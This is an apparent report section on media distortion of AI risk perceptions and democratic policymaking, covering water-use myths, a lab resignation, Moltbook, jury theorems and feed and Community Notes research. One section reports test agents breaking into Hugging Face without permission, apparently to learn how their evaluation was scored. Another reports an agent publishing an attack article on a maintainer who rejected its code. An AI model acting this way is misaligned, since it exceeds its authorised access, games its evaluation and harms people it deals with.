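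Media outlets still repeat the bottle-of-water figure for AI use, though the estimate behind it is outdated. Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) repeated it in June. In July, IT之家's *聊 5 分钟耗一瓶水，AI 会带来水资源危机吗？* (2026) cited a programme on the Chinese state broadcaster's website claiming that five minutes of chatting with AI uses a bottle of water and that the whole AI industry uses 1.5 million bottles a second. At half a litre each, that is about 24 trillion litres a year. The UN report, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*, projects 9.3 trillion litres for all the world's data centres in 2030. The Chinese figure covers more than data centres, which may explain part of the difference.

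The bestselling book *Empire of AI* contained a larger error. In it, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the town's entire population. A government document had labelled residents' water use as litres instead of cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Masley questioned the number, and Hao (2025) published a correction with the arithmetic. Google's 169 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres that the town's 88,000 or so residents used in 2019.

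Masley and Hao still disagree about how much water the plant would have used. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley estimates 22% of the town's consumption. Hao used the maximum that Google could draw, because any lower figure would be speculation and companies sometimes ask for more water later. Google has since halted the project, so there will be no actual usage to measure.

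Hao's correction was public and specific, but others drew conclusions from the wider debate that the numbers don't support. WIRED reports that two leaders of an industry coalition described data centres' water use as "minimal and often recycled". That is defensible as a national average, but water shortages are local. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that data centres consumed about 0.2% of America's freshwater in 2023, and most of them served the wider internet rather than AI. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that water isn't a nationwide crisis in the near term, but data centres will be a big problem in places already short of water.

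The same confusion affects energy. Masley compares the energy used by a whole conversation with a chatbot to running a microwave for about a minute, which suggests that individuals needn't feel guilty about using one. But the comparison doesn't show whether a town's grid can supply a new data centre, which is what many of the communities seeking moratoria want to know. Bateman and Masley discuss this concern in a longer conversation.

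Engagement may have helped keep the bottle figure in circulation, but it isn't the only explanation. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that myths about AI's environmental effects arise because companies disclose so little, and that the companies themselves suffer when people overestimate the harm. In Hao's case, the cause was a wrong unit in an official document.

### A resignation with 169 million views

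In seven posts on X on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for companies to pace the growth of AI capabilities.

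The story's central facts needed no correction, since colleagues confirmed that such fears were real, but details changed as people passed it on. SmarterArticles quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Paddo's summary gives this as over 10% "this decade", which ends in 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030, so the new wording more than doubles the implied risk per year.

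The qualifications were also easy to miss. Coxon wrote in one post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and in another that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake. Someone who saw only the first post would think insiders agree more than Coxon said they did.

Coxon and the people writing about him emphasized different facts about his career. Bode pointed out that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Coxon mentioned three years of research at the two companies. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before he would have received his stock, which makes a financial motive less likely. These facts are compatible, but readers who saw only one could differ sharply on how much to trust him.

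Within three days the story had a partisan version too. In *The Birth of a Panic*, Thorne (2026) told readers of the conservative site PJ Media that the alarm was an orchestrated launch. According to SmarterArticles, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising concerns about things that wouldn't happen. Thorne's readers would have heard of the resignation and might have come away less worried.

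SmarterArticles thinks the week raised public fear. It cites a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and compares this with 53% the previous October. But the earlier poll asked whether that outcome was likely, and more people will agree that something is a moderate risk than that it is likely. News of OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, also broke on the day Coxon resigned (Josh of Arc, 2026, *What the Hell Happened This Week?*). Some people who became more worried that week may have been reacting to what AI had just done.

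The effect on politics is just as hard to isolate. In a reply to Josh of Arc's article, the writer Claire Berlinski predicted the affair would have no effect in Congress. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but they had announced it on September 3, before Coxon posted anything.

The thread reached an enormous audience without obviously misinforming it. Whether it made the danger look too large depends on how large the danger is, and view counts don't measure that.

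### Can AI "go rogue"?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Many news stories reported more briefly that AI had "gone rogue".

In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli objects to saying that AI agents "go rogue". Navaroli compares the agents to a child in the family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. The column also argues that describing AI in human terms lets companies avoid responsibility, because it hides the flaws that people designed into the system. In September the Associated Press similarly advised journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want,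 or understand" and that reporters should explain what a system does, who built it and whom it could affect.

The dispute confuses whether the agents have anything like human motives with whether they did something harmful that nobody had authorised. A journalist can reject the first claim and still report the second, which matters more for judging the danger. A computer worm has no motives, but it can still shut down a hospital. The comparison with a child may also make the incident look too small, since hotels give guests the Wi-Fi password, whereas Hugging Face hadn't invited the agents in.

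"OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would put responsibility on the company, but could suggest that its staff had ordered the attack. "OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems without permission" also puts responsibility on the company, without suggesting that staff ordered the attack. That wording is still alarming, so following the Associated Press's advice needn't make coverage calmer.

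Word choice may matter less than either side assumes. In the experiment described earlier, portraying AI in human terms made little or no difference to nearly all of the readers' views. Most people in the focus groups held that summer hadn't heard of the break-in, so the coverage couldn't have exaggerated it for them, whatever verb the headlines used.

### The bots that turned out to be people

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a discussion site where only AI agents could post. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency linked to the site rose 1,800% in 24 hours.

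People had produced much of this. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million claimed agents. In an essay for the Journal of Democracy (2026), the political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos recounts that one viral manifesto about the end of the "age of humans" came from a man who thought it would be funny to pose as a language model.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much the agents did by themselves. The software normally woke each agent at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a steady rhythm, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, and counted agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least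 five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Technical faults can also cause irregular timing, so it doesn't prove that a person was involved. The site's 44-hour shutdown provided a check. Owners had to reconnect their agents manually afterwards, and the agents with irregular timing came back first, as expected if people were actively running them.

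Despite the hoax, the agents' activity did show many of the statistical patterns of human communities, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found these patterns in an analysis of over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

Anastasopoulos argues that engagement beat expertise because specialists responded days after the hype began and reached a fraction of its audience. The essay gives no audience figures, but the order of events fits this account. Still, the correction was quick by most standards, as the security breach took the site offline within about four days of its launch. One of the people who traced viral screenshots to marketing accounts, or found that the posts they showed had never existed, worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Weiss-Blatt names among the leading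 organisations behind warnings of AI doom. Someone from an organisation known for warning about AI therefore helped to correct a false alarm.

Moltbook made the danger of AIs plotting look larger than it is and may have drawn attention away from the site's poor security. While people shared screenshots of the apparent plotting, the site's database was unsecured and exposed users' passwords, email addresses and private messages.

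It could also have made the next story harder to believe. Two weeks after Moltbook launched, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that an agent had written an article attacking his character after he rejected its code. Readers who had just learned that people were behind Moltbook had reason to suspect another hoax, but the attack on the volunteer was real, and the agent's operator later came forward.

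### The likely error for each risk

The four cases are famous ones, so they can't show how often coverage of AI misleads people. Together with the earlier evidence on content and beliefs, they support these judgements:

| Risk | How media probably make it look | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water and energy used by one person's prompts | Too large | Fairly high |
| Strain on water and power in particular places | Too small in national averages, too large in some viral claims | Low to moderate |
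| AI agents acting on their own in viral incidents | Too large when the story first breaks | Low to moderate |
| Loss of control and extinction | Direction unknown | None either way |
| Misuse, such as hacking and fraud | Too small when a stranger story hides it | Low |
| Job loss | Direction unknown | None either way |
| Deepfakes | Direction unknown | None either way |

The water used by a prompt is the most certain case because it can be measured. Even the UN's estimate is about a seventeenth of a bottle. It is less clear what the public believes, since the small survey on energy found mistakes in both directions. Among viral incidents, there is strong evidence that Moltbook misled people, but the break-in at Hugging Face really happened, and two incidents are too few to support a general rule.

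Experts' estimates of extinction risk differ too much to say whether the public's fear of it is excessive. There is moderate evidence, however, that people expect AI to improve more slowly than it probably will. That would make any danger that depends on more capable systems look further away than it is.

Exposure to claims about AI danger varies by audience as well as by risk. In September 2026, someone who followed AI researchers on X could have seen Hubinger's figure dozens of times, sometimes with the shorter deadline attached. Someone whose feed was mostly football and AI-generated animals might have missed the episode, and a regular reader of PJ Media might have seen it described as a political trick. If the first person overestimates the danger and the other two underestimate it, advice to worry less would help only the first.

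## Does democratic input on AI need accurate beliefs?

If the public overestimates some AI risks and underestimates others, those errors matter more for some policy decisions than for others. Residents can know that they don't want a data centre next door without knowing how much water a chatbot uses, but a rule on dangerous models rests on technical facts that few voters can check. Public opinion also reaches lawmakers by several routes, and some depend more on how much people care about an issue than on whether their beliefs about it are accurate.

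### How opinions reach lawmakers

Campaign groups commission polls to pressure particular politicians. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) publicised surveys from the districts of two House members whose bill would limit state AI laws. Demand Progress' *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) used a poll to press Democratic leaders, one of whom had avoided taking a position on banning state AI laws. These polls are evidence of opinion, but the group that pays for a poll also picks the questions, and some respondents may never have thought about the issue.

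In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Americans didn't know the ban was in a large budget bill when the House passed the bill in May. When pollsters asked about the ban, voters opposed it by three to one. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. The vote matched the poll, but state legislators had also lobbied against the ban, so the poll may have made no difference.

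Governments also ask the public for comments. In early 2025 the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan. People who answer a consultation are rarely typical of the public, and officials are free to ignore them. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff cites critics who call some of these exercises "participation-washing" because they only appear to give the public influence.

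Local opposition to data centres has had more visible results. *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to rein them in. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised, so the tally overstates opposition nationwide, but national surveys still find a lot of it. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Excluding the neutral answers, 70% were opposed, so the two polls may differ less than they seem to.

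Voter opposition to data centres also helped shape key races in the elections for office held that day, in which Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who took a hard line against data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In South Carolina, Stan reports, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

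It is harder to say how many votes AI changed. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. To know whether they lost because they were boosters, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who won in similar districts were boosters too. Voters were also angry about prices and corruption. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that data centres had become part of that anger, because their builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher electricity bills.

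Elections also give voters few ways to express a view on a specific policy. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in June after a rival industry network spent more than $8 million against him. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so we can't conclude from the result that voters rejected it.

Exaggerated or incomplete news could influence legislation without changing voters' beliefs, because lawmakers read the news themselves. On September 13, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senator Adam Schiff of California pointed to the week's news and warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress must heed AI experts and industry executives. Two days later, senators from both parties were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in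 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Do politicians respond to beliefs or to salience?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Daniel Schiff's study, which compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. In weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more about AI than usual, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on it than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. More coverage in The New York Times was associated with a smaller increase of 13%. Congress had little apparent effect on how much the public posted.

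These figures measure attention on Twitter, not beliefs or legislation. The tweets also predate ChatGPT, and the same event could have prompted both groups to post. Schiff found a statistically significant link when the public discussed AI's economic role but not when it discussed ethics, and concludes that the public has no special influence on ethical questions. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the estimates were 20% for economic posts and 13% for ethical ones, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

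Legislators can also respond to a story that voters have never heard. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy, with some emails telling a story and others offering expert information. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the stories engaged legislators as much as the expertise did. Discussions of ethical harm also engaged them as much as arguments about economic competitiveness, regardless of party. A vivid but unusual case could therefore get a legislator's attention as easily as a careful analysis, though engaging with an email is much easier than voting for a bill.

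Research on other issues suggests that salience strongly affects how well policy follows public opinion. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared opinion with state law on 39 policies. States where a policy was more popular were more likely to have it, yet laws matched the majority's view only half the time. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) notes that laws in that study matched opinion better on issues people cared about, and finds that states are more likely to change a law to fit opinion when the majority is large.

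Even this may overstate the public's influence. *Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy across them. Pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, so studies that start from polls may miss the many decisions that get little public attention.

Salience may work partly by helping politicians learn what voters want. *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion* found that elected representatives in Belgium, Canada, Switzerland and Germany judged opinion more accurately on issues they thought mattered to voters. On AI, politicians may also be hearing from an unrepresentative group. The polling company Verasight found that confirmed voters, especially those who vote in primaries, were more sceptical of AI and more supportive of oversight than people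 who don't vote.

A belief that nobody acts on, such as the fear of extinction among voters who consider AI a low priority, probably has little effect on policy. Its accuracy would matter much more if it became important to voters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even when individual voters often make mistakes, a majority of them can be right nearly all the time. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose *n* people, where *n* is odd, vote between two options, and each has the same chance *p* of choosing the correct one. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

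$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

When *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as *n* grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, we would expect about 551 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer votes are correct, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

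Now suppose a shared media error lowers everyone's accuracy to 45% on 30% of the questions. The majority is almost always wrong on those questions, for the same reason that it is almost always right on the rest. The majority's overall accuracy is about 0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or 70%.

| Number of voters | Majority right, without the shared error | Majority right, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
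| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 101 | 84% | 64% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 70% |

The shared error lowers an individual's accuracy by only three percentage points, but it lowers a large electorate's by 30. The electorate's accuracy falls further because everyone makes the same mistake at the same time. If 1,001 voters were each right 52% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 90% of the time, and adding voters would raise that figure.

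Exaggeration does limited harm if most voters still get a question right, but slightly more of it can make the majority reliably wrong. If coverage lowered voters' accuracy on the affected questions to 51% instead of 45%, the majority of 1,001 voters would be right on about 74% of them, and a larger electorate would do better.

### What the theorem assumes

The basic theorem requires all of the following:

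- There are two options, and one of them is correct whatever the vote.
- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
- All voters are equally competent.
- One voter's error doesn't make another's more likely.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but their errors still aren't independent because they share evidence and ways of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The entry describes a more realistic theorem, in which a very large group is only as accurate as the evidence its members share. The majority is right when that evidence supports the right answer, and right half the time when it favors neither answer. In the example above, the evidence misleads people on 30% of questions, so no electorate can be right on more than 70% of them.

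Replacing voters with experts doesn't remove this problem. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels also share a single body of evidence. Ten specialists who have read the same safety report from an AI company could all be wrong for the same reason.

The first assumption, that one option is objectively correct, is the hardest to meet in AI policy. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls it the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. The question "Can this model help an amateur make a dangerous virus?" has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. But "How long should patients wait for a useful medical AI so that others are safer?" depends both on facts and on how to weigh the patients' interests against other people's. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers too, but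 voters and experts don't agree on what they are. A majority vote can still settle the matter fairly, but the theorems give no reason to think the majority is right.

### Sunstein against Slovic and Kahan

Because risk policy mixes facts and values, people disagree about how far officials should defer to public fear. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that fear often misdirects regulation. He proposed giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and who weigh costs against benefits. In *Misfearing* (2006), he wrote that people sometimes fear things that pose little danger and sometimes neglect serious dangers.

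Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein's account leaves out culture. People judge risks partly by their view of what a good society looks like. Much of what Sunstein calls irrational fear therefore expresses values. Slovic's earlier finding that people dread involuntary risks supports this view. Two technologies can be equally likely to kill someone but differ in whether people consented to the risk, or in whether those who profit also bear the danger.

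Sunstein answered that cultural influence on beliefs about facts is just another source of error. Officials shouldn't neglect people's values, he wrote, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) objected that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions. They added that cultural outlooks shape experts' judgements too.

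Part of the disagreement was testable. If cultural conflict over risk came from quick, careless thinking, people who reason more carefully should disagree less. But the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan's research group, reported that in its studies over the following decade, the people most disposed to careful reasoning were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

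This counts against Sunstein's explanation of the errors more than against his conclusion, because someone who reasons skilfully towards the view her side already holds can still be wrong about the climate. It also suggests that giving people more information may not correct their errors when views on a risk have become a mark of political identity, as may be starting to happen with AI.

### An example: approval before release

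Suppose the government has to decide whether to require AI companies to get its approval before releasing a powerful model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give the government that power and override state AI laws.

A mistaken belief about risk can change which policies the public supports. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a review would halve that chance but delay the release, at a cost of $3 billion. The review would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, so it isn't worth the cost. If the public thinks the chance of damage is 10%, it will expect the review to prevent $5 billion and will support it. The review breaks even when the chance of damage is 6%.

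This kind of case worries Sunstein because a factual error reverses the decision. But some errors don't change it. For example, a voter who thinks the chance is 20% when it is really 10% supports the review either way.

On Slovic and Kahan's view, the calculation is incomplete because it ignores that the 2% risk falls on people who never agreed to it, while the company keeps most of the profit. A citizen could accept the experts' figure and still want a review, just as she might want a landlord to get permission before storing explosives in her building. Experts can estimate how likely an explosion is, but they have no special authority on whether the landlord may take that risk without asking.

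We can partly separate the two by asking her whether she would still want the review if the chance were 2%. If she changes her mind, her support depended on a belief that may need correcting; otherwise, correcting the belief wouldn't change her position. Pollsters should also mention a policy's drawbacks. In Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress. The two questions differ in other ways, but the lower figure probably better reflects what people would accept in practice.

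Sunstein's approach works best when experts can agree on an estimate. They can't for the most serious AI risks, and their estimates could easily fall on both sides of the break-even point. An agency would then have to choose which experts to believe and how cautious to be, and the second choice is again a question of values.

### When only the ranking of issues is distorted

Media could also distort a democracy's priorities even if its citizens estimate every risk correctly. Suppose a legislature has time for one AI bill this year. Voters have accurate beliefs about both data centres and dangerous models, but their feeds and the advertisements they see are mostly about data centres. Politicians therefore hear little about dangerous models and pass a bill on data centres. Testing the accuracy of voters' beliefs would not reveal this distortion.

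To call a ranking of issues distorted, we need a standard other than accuracy, such as the order people would choose if they considered all the issues together. By that standard, voters in 2026 may have been right to put data centres first, since many were already paying higher electricity bills. But political campaigning also drew their attention to the issue. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres.

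An election decided by one AI issue may change little on the others. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is a sceptic and 5 a booster, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. On safety, jobs, regulation and national security, the parties' averages were close. Replacing Republicans with Democrats should therefore change policy on data centres more than policy on dangerous models, unless the new members differ from their party's average.

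The effect of feeds on which issues people prioritize deserves more attention than it gets. The experiment on X found that a ranked feed changed which issues people wanted politicians to deal with, and politicians respond better to salient issues. The evidence for each of these two steps is better than the evidence that feeds change people's estimates of AI risk, though nobody has tested the steps together for AI.

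### When people misread one another

People decide what to say partly by guessing what others think. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold one view but believe the others hold another. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a well-known example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 research on drinking at Princeton University. Students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. In a survey of 94 students about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to act on their views and felt more alienated from the university.

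The same could happen with AI. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents want AI systems to need approval before release, but everyone believes that only 300 do. If people speak up only when they think they are in the majority, only the other 400 will speak. The town's representative in Congress would hear one side, and each silent resident would take the others' silence as proof that few people agree with her.

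Real people are less timid than this, and the Princeton result is a correlation among students, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be. But there is reason to think feeds make such mistakes more likely. On Bluesky, an engagement-based feed made people worse at judging what others found acceptable to post. Someone with accurate beliefs about AI who sees mostly furious posts about it may still conclude that everyone who wants regulation is an extremist, and keep her own moderate support for it to herself.

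### Who decides what counts as calibrated?

Asking for accurate beliefs can become a way to ignore people. An AI company that dislikes a proposed law could call the law's supporters "poorly calibrated", pick experts who agree with the company, and treat their estimates as the truth. Estimates of extinction risk depend largely on which experts are chosen. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* says that experts and elite meetings already get far more attention than the public's views, and calls this a democratic blind spot.

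Critics of the public also tend to apply this standard selectively. They rarely ask whether people who want less regulation have accurate beliefs, although many Americans seem to underestimate how fast AI is likely to progress. Experts have underestimated AI progress too, and nobody suggested they should lose their say over AI policy.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but holds that nobody can identify the more competent ones beyond reasonable doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that people excluded from a decision could rightly object to being ruled by those included. This argument has some force for AI, because neither insiders nor outsiders have a track record on the most serious risks.

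These are good reasons not to use calibration to decide whose views count, but facts still need checking. Abandoning those checks would mostly help whoever can afford to spread false claims. Companies gain if people wrongly believe a model is safe, and campaigners gain if people wrongly believe it is about to escape. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues that ordinary citizens can judge which experts to trust, but that irresponsible media, politically divided social circles and cultural loyalties make them less inclined to do it well. This suggests it would be better to improve those conditions and leave the decision with the public.

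Officials can correct a particular claim without dismissing the person who makes it. If a resident tells a planning meeting that every email written by AI uses a bottle of water, somebody should correct her, but she may still be right that the data centre will raise her electricity bill.

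## What could give policymakers better-informed public input?

An official who corrects one resident at a planning meeting doesn't reach everyone else who saw the same claim in a feed. Platforms could change what people see, volunteers and journalists could correct false claims, and governments and pollsters could ask the public better questions. Researchers have tested corrections and changes to feeds mainly on party politics and false rumours, so we can only infer how they would affect beliefs about AI risk. However, organisers have already held several public deliberations about AI itself.

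### Less hostile feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested what happens when people see fewer or more hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension. A language model checked political posts in their feeds for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and biased treatment of disputed facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people saw. For one week, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added more to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

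People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval: 0.15 to 4.06), while people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Some kept their usual feeds, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of five alternatives:

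- The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
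- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The true effect may be larger, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32, so a calmer feed need not drive users away. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that several team members are now building feeds of this kind for Bluesky.

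None of the five feeds, including the one that added news, significantly changed what people knew about the news. That feed reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any other.

Feeds that rank posts by tone or by appeal to both parties can still spread false claims. Suppose one user writes a furious post correctly reporting that a company hid a failed safety test, while another writes a thoughtful, kind post wrongly assuring readers that the problem is solved. A feed that rewards compassion and demotes outrage would favour the second post. Similarly, if Republicans and Democrats both believe that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every email, a feed that promotes posts both sides like could spread the mistake further.

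Calmer feeds might still help people judge one another's views, as the "diversified extremity" feed did on Bluesky. But Stray and colleagues found no change in how much people thought others supported political violence, so this benefit may depend on the feed's design.

### How Community Notes selects corrections

Community Notes, which X launched in 2021, deals with accuracy more directly. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

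Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, describe how the software does this. It estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then gives a higher score to notes that win approval across viewpoints. In its basic form, the model predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

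Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that shared opinions don't explain, and a note needs a high *i*ₙ to appear.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and 80 of the raters belong to one political camp:

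| | Approval in the camp of 80 | Approval in the camp of 20 | Total approving | Midpoint of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78 | 52.5% |
| Note B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 70% |

Note A would win a simple vote. But if the camps have equal and opposite viewpoints, the model scores each note at roughly the midpoint of the two camps' approval rates, so Note B scores higher.

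### Speed and reach of notes

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes in spring 2023, of which 6,757 had a note displayed by X. They compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted mix of posts that had grown in the same way but never got a note. Once a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared (1 − 11.6/46.1).

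*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that in the program's first four years, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed Community Note ever had one displayed, and the average delay was 26 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

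AI systems now write some of X's Community Notes, though people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86% growth in notes shown, mostly by covering posts for which no person had proposed a note. In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters approved 13% of AI-written notes and 18% of human-written ones. But the AI had to submit its notes later, so they received fewer ratings. Raters also rejected fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful (1% against 4%).

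The evidence that notes improve beliefs is encouraging but less settled. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes research in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. It also describes one team's initial estimate that notes cut the spread of such posts by 61%, and the team's later finding of no effect on engagement. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), notes and suggested news articles reduce belief in misleading posts about equally.

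The best way to correct a rumour may depend on the type of rumour. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which notes worked particularly well against rumours people hoped were true, while news articles worked better against rumours people feared. If this applies to AI, a note would suit a false report that AI has cured a disease, but a news article would be better for a false report that AI has seized a power station.

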